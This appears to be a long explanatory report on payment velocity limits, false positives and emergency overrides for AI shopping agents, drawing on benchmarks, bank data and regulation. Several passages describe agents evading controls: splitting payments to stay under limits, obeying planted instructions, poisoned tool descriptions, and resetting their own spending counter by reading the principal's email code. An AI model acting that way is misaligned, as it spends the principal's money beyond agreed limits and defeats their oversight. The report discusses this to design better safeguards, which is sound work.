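A lock lets the server check only one payment at a time, so slow checks can create a queue. The server can handle 100 payments a second if each check takes 10 milliseconds, but only ten if each takes 100. At the slower speed, an agent sending twenty payments a second would make the queue grow, and within about two seconds new requests would wait longer than Stripe allows.

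Reservations also tie up money. In the experiment with three agents, the software could not know the exact cost of a call in advance, so it reserved 31 units for each. Only one reservation fitted into the budget of 60, and the software refused the other two calls even though the budget had room for one of them. *Token Budgets* found that its default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. A business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents would set aside as much as $3,000 to spend $500. More exact estimates nearly eliminated the excess but added 939 to 1,749 milliseconds to each call, which would use up much of Stripe's two-second limit.

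Card payments avoid most of this problem because the merchant states the price first, so only possible extras need a margin. With a 15% margin on online purchases, a $500 budget covers about $435 of purchases at any one time. The margin becomes available again once the merchant collects the final amount. According to Stripe, that normally happens within 24 hours, but a hotel or airline can take a month.

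In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) measured how budget rules affect spending and response times. They built a server that sells data to agents. An agent requests the data and receives a price, then pays and repeats the request with a single-use token as proof of payment. The server refuses any payment above $10 and any payment that would take the day's spending above $100. The payments imitate UPI, India's instant payment system, but involve no real money. The researchers ran six scenarios, including ordinary use, overspending and two kinds of attack, with the rules on and off.

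The rules reduced spending by 27%, from $550 to $400. The whole saving came from ordinary use, where the agent tried to spend $200, and overspending, where it tried to spend $150, because the rules held each to $100. The cap worked in the test, but the percentage saved depends entirely on how much the agent tried to spend.

Average response time reportedly rose from 442 to 477 milliseconds, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for each scenario, which average 480 milliseconds with the rules off and 477 with them on. Both of those averages include a scenario with a deliberate two-second pause. In ordinary use, the response time fell from 107 to 87 milliseconds, probably because the server refused half the payments and refusing a payment is quicker than settling it. The check seems to add little delay, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

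The reported success rate of 52.8% is the plain average of the rates in the six scenarios, including two attack scenarios where the correct rate is zero, so it doesn't measure false positives. In ordinary use, half the payments succeeded, and the server refused the rest because they exceeded the budget.

Uddin and colleagues also argue that spending can never exceed the budget as long as the server checks the budget before it commits each payment. But overlapping payments can still exceed it. If the agent has spent $90 of its $100, two $10 payments can both pass the check before the server records either, and the total reaches $110. In the sequence they describe, the server checks the budget and records the settlement in a later step. To guarantee the limit, it would need to do both in a single transaction.

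## How thresholds are set and how often they stop honest payments

Whoever sets a cap or velocity-check threshold decides how much fraud to let through and how many honest payments to stop. An honest payment that a rule flags or blocks is a false positive.

### Fixed, group and personal thresholds

A fixed threshold applies the same number to every customer, as in Adyen's rule on repeated use of an email address. Adyen advises merchants to fit the number to their own shoppers, because honest customers buy more often from some businesses than from others. A merchant can also set several spending thresholds, so that $300 in a day adds a little to the risk score and $1,000 adds a lot.

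Fixed thresholds are easy to explain and work from a customer's first payment. But a limit of $500 a day is far more than most students spend, so a thief can take a lot from a student's card before reaching it. Many washing machines cost more than $500, so the same limit also stops honest purchases by families.

A personal threshold is based on the account's own history. One common method takes the account's average daily spending and adds a few standard deviations, a measure of how much that spending usually varies. If the method adds three, a cardholder who averages $60 a day with a standard deviation of $40 has a threshold of $180. Someone who averages $300 with a standard deviation of $150 has a threshold of $750. A $400 theft would exceed the first cardholder's threshold but might not exceed the second's.

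A group threshold falls between the two, with one figure for frequent travellers, say, and another for students. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020), a review of 45 papers, describes an experiment in which Carcillo and colleagues compared all three approaches. They looked for payments that were unusual for cardholders in general, for the individual card, or for a group of similar cardholders, and the group approach worked best. A likely reason is that one card has too few payments to show what is normal, while the whole population varies too much.

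Many of the studies in the survey used velocity measurements, usually the number and total value of a card's recent payments. One team calculated them over eight periods, from one hour to a week. The measurements are misleading when a cardholder's life changes, such as during a trip abroad or a sudden illness. They also miss spending on cards from other banks.

A patient thief can also raise a personal threshold. Suppose a rule flags any payment above three times the average of the last ten. If the average is $10, the thief can make ten payments of $25, which raises the threshold from $30 to $75. Ten payments of $70 then raise it to $210. Adding a fixed cap would limit how high the threshold could go.

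### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent. A rule catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

The rule raises 2,078 alarms, of which 80 are right, or about one in 26. The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *r* the share of frauds the rule catches and *f* the share of honest payments it flags, then:

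precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Catching all 100 frauds would raise the rule's precision only from 3.8% to 4.8%. For half of its alarms to be real fraud, the rule would have to flag no more than 0.08% of honest payments, one twenty-fifth of the share it flags now.

Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, tried to reduce the number of honest payments flagged as fraud (false positives) at the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's system had a precision of 0.1166, meaning about one in nine of the payments it flagged was fraudulent. The researchers used software to generate more than 200 measurements for each payment, such as the card's average payment and the usual time between payments, and trained a new model on them. They set its threshold to catch at least 89% of fraud. In a test on 1.85 million payments, precision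 rose to 0.41 and false positives fell from 289,124 to 53,592.

The 0.41 is high largely because of the test data. Every card in the test had been used fraudulently at some point, and about 2.3% of the payments on those cards were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% of the bank's 900 million payments. The new model wrongly flagged about 3% of honest payments in the test. At that rate across all the bank's cards, only about one alarm in 250 would be for a fraudulent payment, though the model might do better on cards that had never been used fraudulently.

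### What a false positive costs

Higher precision alone did not save BBVA money. To estimate the cost of false positives, Wedge and colleagues assumed that half the wrongly blocked sales would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose its fee of 1.75% of the price on the rest. They counted missed frauds at full value, assuming the bank would repay the customer.

| System | False positives | Cost of false positives | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
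|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, precision 0.41 | 53,592 | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The new model missed only slightly more frauds than the existing system, but the ones it missed were much larger. The researchers therefore multiplied each payment's probability of fraud by its amount and set a new threshold on the result. A 10% chance of fraud on a €1,000 payment then ranked above a 50% chance on a €20 payment. Precision fell to roughly 0.22, but the total cost was about €190,000 lower than under the existing system.

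When the researchers used card histories up to 35 days out of date, the amount-weighted version of the model kept its precision but saved about €67,000 less. A personal threshold can therefore be based on last month's spending, even though a velocity limit needs an up-to-date running total.

This method counts only the bank's costs. By this estimate, an average false positive cost BBVA about €1.10, although the blocked payment was worth about €126. The estimate leaves out the merchant's loss, which can be the whole sale, and the loss of customers who stop using the card. A bank that counts costs this way can justify stopping many honest payments to prevent one large fraud.

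The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Suppose a false positive costs *c*, a missed fraud costs *L*, and the probability that a payment is fraudulent is *q*. Approving the payment costs *q* × *L* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *q*) × *c*. Flagging is cheaper when:

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

If a false positive costs $5, it makes sense to flag a $500 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 1%. For a $5 payment, the probability has to be above 50%.

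This calculation would let through most card testing, because the test payments are small. Wickramanayake and colleagues describe studies that avoid the problem by setting *L* to the card's remaining credit, since a thief whose test succeeds may spend all of it. On a card with $4,000 left, a $1 payment would be worth flagging if the probability of fraud were at least 0.12%. For an agent's card with $100 left under a lifetime cap, the threshold is 4.8%. A tight velocity limit allows a more lenient velocity check, because a missed fraud can't cost as much.

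More recent estimates of the cost of false declines (honest payments that a merchant or issuer refuses) differ almost ninefold. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (Van Wezel and Shipper, 2026) puts the worldwide cost at $213 billion in 2025 and forecasts $297 billion by 2029. *Payment optimization in the digital era*, from the US bank PNC, gives $443 billion a year, while PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* cites an estimate of $50 billion. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because PNC includes payments that fail when card details are out of date, which no change to a fraud threshold would fix.

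Merchants can count the orders they reject, but they can only estimate how many were honest, because few rejected customers come back to prove that theirs was. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) found that merchants rejected an average of 5.2% of online orders on suspicion of fraud. About 65% of merchants put their false-positive rate between 2% and 10%, and another 13% put it higher. If those rates refer to all orders, a large part of the rejected 5.2% must have been honest.

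Van Wezel and Shipper recommend that issuers consider the customer's history, the merchant and whether the payment is a regular one, rather than apply one threshold to everyone. A long-standing customer's Netflix subscription should not face the same test as a first payment to an unknown merchant. This advice suits people with years of card use, but a new AI agent has no such record.

### Thresholds built for human shoppers

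Agents check out faster than people. PayPal advises sellers to watch for rapid purchases and bulk orders placed within seconds, but notes that these don't always indicate fraud. FICO, which sells fraud detection to banks, argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that agents' legitimate speed "kills velocity as a signal".

Unusual speed can probably still be a warning sign when the buyer is an AI agent. The payment processor Worldpay lists card velocity checks among the features that help identify a trusted agent. Forty orders in a minute would be strange for an agent that normally orders groceries once a week, even though software can easily place them. That speed would look normal only if the agent's usual work involved bursts.

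Issuers can't simply raise their thresholds for all fast payments, because thieves use software too. Visa reported in November 2025 that malicious payments by bots had risen 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. To raise thresholds only for agents, issuers would need a reliable way to recognise them. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns in *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* that some agents work through ordinary browsers and that attackers will copy whatever passes as human. Higher thresholds for agents would give thieves a reason to copy agents instead of people.

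Agents may also share internet addresses. If 1,000 people used agents on the same company's server, and each agent bought one thing a day from the same merchant, the merchant would see about 42 orders an hour from one address. A threshold of ten an hour would flag most of them. Adyen already warns that two shoppers on the same office network can share an address. After blocking a stolen card, Stripe flags the same address and device for other payment methods across its network, so one thief's agent could lead it to flag payments by other agents on the same server.

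Sadanani's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* lists other signals that fraud systems use to recognise people, including mouse movements, battery level and window size. None of these exists when an agent sends its order directly from a server. Stripe, where Sadanani works, instead relies on the buyer's payment history, because a customer who is new to one merchant has often paid another through Stripe.

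The buyer's history helps identify the buyer but is a poor guide to how the agent will behave. Someone who has bought one pair of shoes a year might have an agent stock an office. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) points out that a rule based on history can't refuse every payment from an agent with no history, because every new customer has none. Until the agent has a record, the issuer has to use a fixed threshold or borrow one from similar agents. FICO says that nobody yet has a baseline for normal agent behaviour, so choosing similar agents is difficult.

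Automatic retries cause a different kind of false alarm because they can resemble card testing. One Adyen rule raises the risk score after several refusals in a row. In *How do I manage Velocity rules?*, Adyen advises merchants not to give most velocity rules a very high score, to avoid blocking honest shoppers. The exception is the rule for repeated use of one Visa or Mastercard number, for which Adyen recommends a score of 100 to counter card testing. An agent that makes all its purchases with one card is especially likely to trigger that rule.

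Retries can also keep an agent blocked, because Adyen counts refused attempts too. Suppose a merchant blocks a card after more than five attempts in an hour. An agent makes five honest purchases, has a sixth refused, and retries every ten minutes. Each retry is the sixth attempt in the past hour, so the refusals continue for as long as the agent keeps trying. If the counter included only approved payments, as Cross River's does, a retry would succeed once the earlier purchases were more than an hour old.

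Nobody seems to have measured how often velocity limits stop honest payments by real shopping agents. *Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts* (Financial IT, 2026) reports a warning from a company that sells help with payment disputes, but gives no rate. *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026) quotes a manager at the retailer Ashley Furniture who concluded that rule-based detection "was not going to be sufficient" for its sales through agents. According to Sadanani, fraud on Stripe's agent shopping service has been near zero so far. If so, the base-rate problem is even worse there, and almost every alarm is false.

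### What Agentic Commerce Bench measured

Agentic Commerce Bench tests how well software can spot improper payments by agents and how many honest ones it flags. Srivastava and Paul, who work at Gordon AI, took prices from 1,647 paid online services and failure rates from 1,068 real settlements. They used these to generate sessions, each a series of actions by one agent. The agents pay through x402, a system in which software pays for a service before receiving it.

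Each simulated agent has a spending limit between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so a five-cent payment can be over the limit for one agent and ordinary for another. Honest traffic includes price changes, failed payments and retries. About 20% of payments fail, and agents retry 70% of those. In 65% of the retries, the agent leaves out the identifier that would mark the payment as a repeat and pays twice.

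Seven detectors check the payments for warning signs such as unusual prices, unfamiliar payees and duplicate charges. Another checks the agent's written reasoning. The researchers set the thresholds using honest traffic alone, aiming to flag no more than 10% of honest sessions, and then tested the system on 20 classes of fraud.

| Family | Class | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | Spending over the limit | 0.90 |
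| | Velocity | 0.11 |
| | Purchases outside the agent's field | 0.03 |
| | Substituted payee | 0.06 |
| | Reused payment identifier | 0.96 |
| | False identity | 1.00 |
| Evasion | Ratcheting (gradually larger payments) | 0.89 |
| | Splitting a payment to stay under a limit | 0.53 |
| | Payee rotation | 0.00 |
| | Service laundering | 0.06 |
| Genuine but dishonest seller | Overcharging | 0.03 |
| | Price discrimination | 0.06 |
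| | Phantom fees | 0.00 |
| | Drip pricing | 0.43 |
| | Retry farming (profiting from repeat payments) | 1.00 |
| | Silent downgrade to a cheaper service | 0.04 |
| Agent's own behaviour | Obeying planted instructions | 0.38 |
| | Planning to evade controls | 0.72 |
| | Actions that contradict stated intent | 0.59 |
| | Poisoned tool description | 0.35 |

The system flagged 6.5% of 1,821 honest sessions. In two repeats with new agents and traffic, it flagged 7.6% and 7.2%. It flagged eight of the twenty fraud classes no more often than honest sessions, so Srivastava and Paul classify its detection of those eight as no better than chance.

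Velocity is arguably a ninth. The system flagged four of the 37 sessions in that class, and it would have flagged two or three at the 6.5% rate for honest sessions. It was far better at detecting ratcheting and spending over the limit, where the detectors compared amounts with the agent's own past spending. This fits the idea that an agent's spending is still a useful sign of fraud, but its speed is a weak one. Ignoring counter lag, a hard cap set at the agent's real limit would do better still.

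The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The software finds a false identity just by checking whether two names match. It catches retry farming with the detector for duplicate charges, which doesn't distinguish deliberate double payments from accidental ones. That detector also flagged 410 of 411 sessions where an agent had paid twice by accident.

Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices can also exceed the quote. About 15% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, and about 5% cost more than 1.45 times. The dishonest sellers charge between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote. With the threshold at 1.45, the system misses most of the fraud, and Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more would mean refusing about a fifth of honest traffic.

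Allowing more false positives does not always catch more fraud. When the researchers allowed the payment detectors to flag 1% of honest sessions, the detectors caught 26% of the fraud. They caught 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. Going from 5% to 10% would therefore have stopped more honest sessions without catching more fraud.

False positives also accumulate across detectors. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest sessions, together flagged 47%. If the detectors erred independently, the figure would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so their mistakes overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. To keep the total at 10%, seven independent detectors could each flag only about 1.5%. Srivastava and Paul instead combined the results into one score and set the threshold on that. A principal who adds one velocity rule after another to an agent's card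 can have the same problem, even if each rule seems lenient.

Reading the agent's reasoning helped detect fraud in some cases. An AI judge gave a suspicion score of 0.95 to an agent's statement that it would split a payment into three to stay under a limit. garak, a widely used security scanner, scored the same statement zero because it looks for attempts to disable a model's safeguards. The AI judge caught 26% of the fraud in the four classes it could observe but flagged 13.3% of honest reasoning. A simpler pattern-matching detector caught 20% and flagged no honest reasoning in the same test.

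The benchmark also gives a reason not to send every flagged payment to a person. The median real payment was $0.007, and the researchers assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. In the test, the system cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, it cost 1.3 times the value it protected. Costs fell below the value of the payments only when the median payment was above about five cents.

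For tiny payments, reviewing the agent makes more sense than reviewing each payment. An agent that spends $0.007 every second spends about $25 an hour, so one $1 review each hour would add 4% to its costs. Reviewing every flagged payment would be affordable for an agent that buys office chairs.

All these figures should be treated with caution, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the detectors, and their company has an interest in the problem. They checked that the benchmark ranked detectors of known strength in the right order, and that irrelevant details such as session length did not reveal the fraud. But the traffic is generated, and the real settlements behind it came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. Each class has only 23 to 46 test sessions, so differences of less than about 0.19 mean little. The attackers also never adapt to the detectors.

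### False positives over a long task

A second simulation produced far fewer false positives. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026) added 1,422 simulated agents, each with a spending limit and a permitted scope, to 1.3 million synthetic card payments. The paper's system compares each payment with the customer's past behaviour and checks the agent's permissions, then approves the payment, sends it for review or rejects it.

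It reviewed or rejected 1.03% of honest payments but approved 34.91% of fraudulent ones. The frauds it caught were mostly the larger ones and made up 82.66% of the fraud by value. At the dataset's fraud rate of about 0.6%, roughly 27% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent. That share would fall to about 6% at the earlier example's rate of one fraud per 1,000 payments.

The system rejected every payment outside an agent's scope. As with the identity check in Agentic Commerce Bench, this mainly shows that the check was switched on. Hijacked agents, which still have valid credentials, were harder to spot, and the system approved 27.29% of their payments. Some of the results are hard to reconcile. In an earlier test, the same type of model caught 95% of fraud, while the full system caught 65%. The counts reported for that earlier test add up to 1,851 more payments than the test set contained.

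The rates of 1.03% and 6.5% are closer than they seem because Ogunsusi counts individual payments, while Srivastava and Paul count sessions that can contain several. If each payment has an independent 1.03% chance of a false positive, a session of six payments has about a 6% chance of at least one.

A rate of false flags that people can tolerate is a serious problem for agents. At 1.03%, a person who makes two card payments a day has an honest payment flagged about once every seven weeks, while an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day has about ten flagged every day. If a task takes 20 payments, the chance that at least one is flagged is 19%. One missing payment can spoil the task, as when an agent books the flights and hotel for a conference but not the ticket. In practice the errors won't be independent, so some agents will have honest payments flagged constantly and others almost never.

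An operator can find out which kind of agent it has before enforcing a threshold. Srivastava and Paul's software has a mode that scores payments without stopping any, and keeps a record the operator can later use to work out what is normal for that agent. After a few weeks, the operator could see how many honest payments each possible threshold would have stopped. In the meantime, a hard cap can limit the damage.

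## What happens at the limit, and how urgent payments get through

When a payment would exceed a limit, the issuer can decline it, ask for more proof, hold the money for a while or block the whole account. The choice matters most when the payment is legitimate and urgent.

### Decline, step-up, delay and freeze

Suppose an agent has spent $460 of a $500 daily limit and tries to order an $80 part. If the issuer declines the payment, the principal has to pay another way, wait until the next day or go without the part. A thief in the same position can't make the $80 purchase but keeps whatever the first $460 bought, and can still spend the last $40.

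A step-up is a demand for extra proof of identity or consent before the payment continues, such as a PIN or a fingerprint on the owner's phone. It takes an honest payer a few seconds and stops a thief who has only the card number. If the principal is asleep, a step-up has the same result as a decline. It also does little against scams, since the victim is the real customer and passes the check. Gan (2026) reported in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that 79% of Singapore's scam cases involved transfers that customers made or authorised themselves. An agent that obeys a planted instruction creates a similar problem, since the principal sees a plausible order from a trusted agent and approves it.

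With a delay, the bank accepts the order but holds the money for hours or days, during which the payer can cancel. This gives a scam victim time to reconsider, but it holds up legitimate payments for just as long. Delays suit bank transfers better than card payments, because a shop expects the card issuer's answer within seconds.

A freeze blocks every payment from the account. It stops a thief completely, but it also stops an honest customer from paying the rent.

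| Response | Cost to an honest payer | Effect on a thief with stolen details | Effect on a scammer who directs the real payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | This purchase, unless the payer has another way to pay | Can spend only up to the limit | Can ask for a smaller payment or another card |
| Step-up | Seconds if the payer is available, hours if not | Fails without the PIN or phone | Usually succeeds, because the victim passes |
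| Delay | Hours or days | Loses the money if the owner notices in time | Loses the money if the victim reconsiders in time |
| Freeze | Every payment until someone lifts it | Can spend nothing more | Can get nothing more from that account |

A decline does more harm if nobody explains it. One bank told the European Banking Authority (EBA) that customers who reached its limit on contactless payments got a standard refusal that gave no reason and didn't mention that the same card would work with a PIN. A person might try the PIN anyway, but an agent may keep retrying. A more useful refusal would state which limit the agent had reached, when the limit renews and who can approve an exception. A thief could learn from the same message that $40 remained, but the limit already allowed the thief to spend it.

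### The European contactless counter

Customers can make contactless card payments without a PIN until they reach a limit, when they must pass a full identity check, which the rules call strong customer authentication. Under the EU rule *Contactless payments at point of sale*, each tap without a PIN can be for up to €50. The issuer must also limit the taps since the last full check, either to a total of €150 or to five taps.

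The EBA confirmed that issuers don't have to apply both tests. The count test lets a customer make five €50 taps, worth €250, before entering a PIN, while the value test lets them buy more than two dozen €5 coffees. The EBA suggests that issuers choose one test at the outset, but they may decide payment by payment, and they can ask the customer to authenticate earlier if they suspect fraud. In a separate answer, the EBA said issuers need to count only payments that went through, so a failed tap doesn't have to use up one of the five.

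The UK used the same structure with higher limits: £100 for a single tap, and either £300 in total or five taps. BRC's *Banks and payment providers will soon be able to amend limits*, a notice from the British retail trade body, puts the average contactless payment at just under £18. At £18 a tap, the value test triggers a PIN check after 16 taps, while the count test triggers one after five. A thief can take £300 under the value test and £500 under the count test. The value test is therefore both less annoying and safer for an average customer. The count test interrupts less often only for customers whose taps average more than £60.

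The difference is much larger for an agent that makes 1,000 two-cent payments a day. A limit of five payments between identity checks would require 200 checks a day to cover $20 of spending, and few people would read the 200th request carefully. With a limit of $150 between checks, the agent would need about one check a week.

### The UK lets firms set their own limits

On 19 March 2026, the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) removed all three UK limits. A bank can now skip the PIN on any contactless payment it identifies as posing "a low level of risk". According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, banks may consider factors including the customer's usual spending, the location, the size of the payment, and the running total or number of taps. A bank can therefore keep the old counter unchanged or use it as one input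 to a velocity check.

The FCA wanted banks to be able to respond to inflation and new technology. It argued that banks would still have good reason to prevent fraud, because they generally have to refund customers for unauthorised payments.

According to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025), 84% of public respondents opposed the plan, and many feared more fraud or wanted to set their own limits. The regulator received only 155 public submissions, all from people who chose to write in, so the figure may not represent customers in general. Diane Brocklebank of the Payments Innovation Forum made a narrower objection in *Electronic Payments International*. She called the £100 cap blunt but said consumers understood it. She worried that people who don't use a banking app might not notice a theft until it had done real damage.

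The FCA replied that most objections assumed banks would raise or remove their limits, which it thought unlikely in the short term. It postponed the change by three months and strengthened its guidance on vulnerable customers and on letting customers set their own limits. So far its prediction looks right. In *Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit*, White (2026) found that most of the providers she spoke to would not offer larger payments from the start. Shops' card terminals and the industry's rules would also have to change before customers could tap for more than £100. The change therefore provides little evidence yet on whether a risk test works better than a fixed counter.

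Personal limits may not help much. Most major high-street banks let customers adjust their contactless limit, but the industry told the FCA that fewer than 1% of eligible customers do. If principals are as passive about their agents, most agents will run on the provider's default limit.

### Who resets the counter for an agent

The contactless counter returns to zero when the customer passes a full identity check in person, by entering a PIN at a shop or a cash machine. The EBA says that passing a check for an online purchase does not reset it. That makes sense for a counter designed to catch a stolen card, because the customer can approve an online purchase from home while a thief is using the card in a shop.

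An agent has no card to tap, and this rule doesn't cover online payments. But a principal could use the same design by letting an agent spend $150 before they must confirm that the spending is as intended. If the security code goes to an email account the agent can read, a correct code doesn't show that the principal confirmed anything, and the agent can reset its own counter whenever it reaches $150. With ten resets, it could spend $1,650 without the principal seeing a single payment.

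The principal therefore needs to confirm on a device or account that the agent cannot operate. This takes some care, since many agents are useful because they can use their principal's email and browser. The confirmation request should also list the payments since the last reset. Otherwise the principal confirms their own identity without checking what the agent bought.

*Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, leaves open how the EU's authentication rules apply to agents. A provider that designs such a reset today can't be sure the reset will satisfy the rules.

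### Rules that slow bank transfers

Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments, and several countries have introduced rules to slow them down.

In the UK, banks have been able to delay suspicious transfers since 30 October 2024. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister who announced the draft law said it would give banks time to "break the fraudster's spell". According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank can delay a payment if, by the end of the business day after it receives the order, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It can then hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, so a transfer ordered on a Friday can wait until the following Thursday.

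The bank may use this time only to contact the payer, the police or others who can help it decide, and it must release the payment as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. It must also tell the payer about the delay, the reason and any information it needs, unless the law forbids this or it suspects the payer of taking part in the fraud. The FCA says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, so exceeding a velocity limit would not be enough by itself to justify a delay. The power does not cover payments that a payee initiates through a card scheme.

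An honest payer can recover interest and late fees that result directly from the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Larger companies can agree with their bank that the power won't apply to them, which might suit a company whose agent pays suppliers at the last minute. A company that keeps the protection should make sure the bank's questions reach a person, because if the agent manages the inbox the bank has on file, it may vouch for its own payment.

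Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB n° 142 de 23/9/2021* (2021) sets a fixed cap of R$1,000, about $200, on transfers between individuals from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. The cap applies to each account's total within one payment system, such as Pix, Brazil's instant payment service. Transfers that a customer schedules between 8 p.m. and midnight also count if they settle before 6 a.m., so a thief can't avoid the cap by scheduling a large payment.

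Customers can ask for a different night limit or register accounts to which they can send more. If they do this online, an increase or a new registration takes at least 24 hours to take effect. For reductions, the central bank's *Instrução Normativa nº 331, de 1º de dezembro de 2022* (2022) required banks to lower an individual's Pix limit immediately and a company's within one business day. Brazil has since limited payments from unfamiliar devices to R$200 each and R$1,000 a day until the bank validates the device, according to The Paypers' *Brazil's Central Bank tightens Pix security on new devices*.

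Singapore's rule is based on the share of an account being withdrawn. Under *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025 to better protect* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025), seven major banks apply it to personal accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital payment would bring the past 24 hours' withdrawals above half the balance, the bank holds that payment and any digital payments that follow for 24 hours, or rejects them. Suppose a customer with S$60,000 sends S$20,000 in the morning and tries to send S$15,000 in the afternoon. The second transfer would bring the total to S$35,000, or 58% of the balance, so the bank stops it.

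Regular bills and standing instructions are exempt. To make any other urgent payment, the customer has to verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Customers can't opt out, according to the *Shared Responsibility Framework* page from OCBC, one of the seven banks. They also can't approve a payee in advance, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025).

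| Country | What triggers the rule | What happens | Way through for an honest payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Delay of up to four business days | The bank releases the payment once it is satisfied |
| Brazil | More than R$1,000 between individuals overnight | No payment above the cap | Register the payee or raise the limit at least 24 hours ahead |
| Singapore | More than half of a large balance leaving within 24 hours | Hold for 24 hours, or rejection | Verify the payment through a branch, cash machine or phone line |

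Brazil and Singapore disagree about approving payees in advance. Brazil relies on the 24-hour wait to expose a fraudulent registration, while Singapore's banks worry that scammers would exploit exceptions. Some customers complained in *The Straits Times* about delays to genuine transfers, and one suggested exempting transfers to a customer's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that scammers sometimes move money between a victim's own accounts before taking it. A bank also can't check who owns an account at another bank.

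There is little evidence of how much fraud these rules prevent. Singapore's banks said their security measures averted S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that was before the 24-hour hold began in October. When the FCA published its guidance, it was planning to collect data on delayed payments, and the guidance includes no results.

The evidence on honest payments is only slightly better. In Brazil, *O Pix e outros meios de pagamento digitais sob supervisão do* (2021) reports that 90% of Pix payments during the restricted hours were for R$500 or less. This suggests that the cap affects few people, but the cap applies to the night's total, so three payments of R$400 would exceed it. Gan acknowledged that Singapore's hold had inconvenienced some honest customers and that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate, but he gave no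 rate.

Upcoming EU rules will also require payment firms to offer spending limits, and the receiving firm to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A commercial summary by Binar adds that an increase to a spending limit will take effect only after a waiting period, modelled on the four-hour wait at Dutch banks.

### Replacing a failed server at 3 a.m.

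None of these waits would help an honest agent with an emergency. Suppose an agent runs the computers for an online shop, and the shop's only server fails at 3 a.m. on Sunday. The shop loses $200 in sales for each hour offline. The agent can rent a replacement for $900 a month, paid in advance, or for $2 an hour, but it has already spent its $500 daily limit. The owner wakes at 7 a.m. If the issuer declines the payment, the shop loses $800 before the owner can pay with another card.

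The owner could have raised the limit in advance for one approved hosting company, letting the agent spend up to $1,000 there in an emergency. This resembles Brazil's registered payees. The agent would then have rented the $900 server at 3:01, and the shop would have lost about $3 in sales. But the extra $1,000 would be available every night, including nights when the agent malfunctions, though a thief could spend it only on hosting. The arrangement also fails if that company has no servers available.

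An override that expires leaves less money exposed. The agent calls someone on duty, who checks that the server is down and allows one payment of up to $900 to that hosting company within the next hour. If approval takes 15 minutes, the shop loses $50. After an hour the permission expires automatically, much as Mastercard's temporary limits do. The arrangement depends on someone answering the phone. Tesco Bank's weekend rota listed the wrong number, so the owner should occasionally test the call.

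The shop could also require a second approver, so that one careless or dishonest person can't release the money. If finding that person takes another 15 minutes, it costs another $50, which is a lot to pay to protect a $900 server but little to protect a $50,000 order. The second approver has to check the facts independently. Otherwise, the same lie could get past both approvers, whether the second is an AI model that reads the same message as the first agent or a colleague who approves whatever the first person approved.

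Partial release means allowing just enough spending to keep things running. The owner could give the agent a $50 emergency reserve, enough to rent a server for a day at $2 an hour. The shop is back online at 3:01, and by the time the owner wakes, the server has cost about $8. The owner can then decide whether to spend the $900.

| Arrangement | Time of payment | Lost sales | Most extra money at risk |
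|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and wait for the owner | 7:00 | $800 | None |
| Hosting company approved in advance | 3:01 | $3 | $1,000, every night |
| Override from a person on duty | 3:15 | $50 | $900, for one hour |
| Override with a second approver | 3:30 | $100 | $900, for one hour, and only if both people get it wrong |
| Emergency reserve | 3:01 | $3 | $50 |

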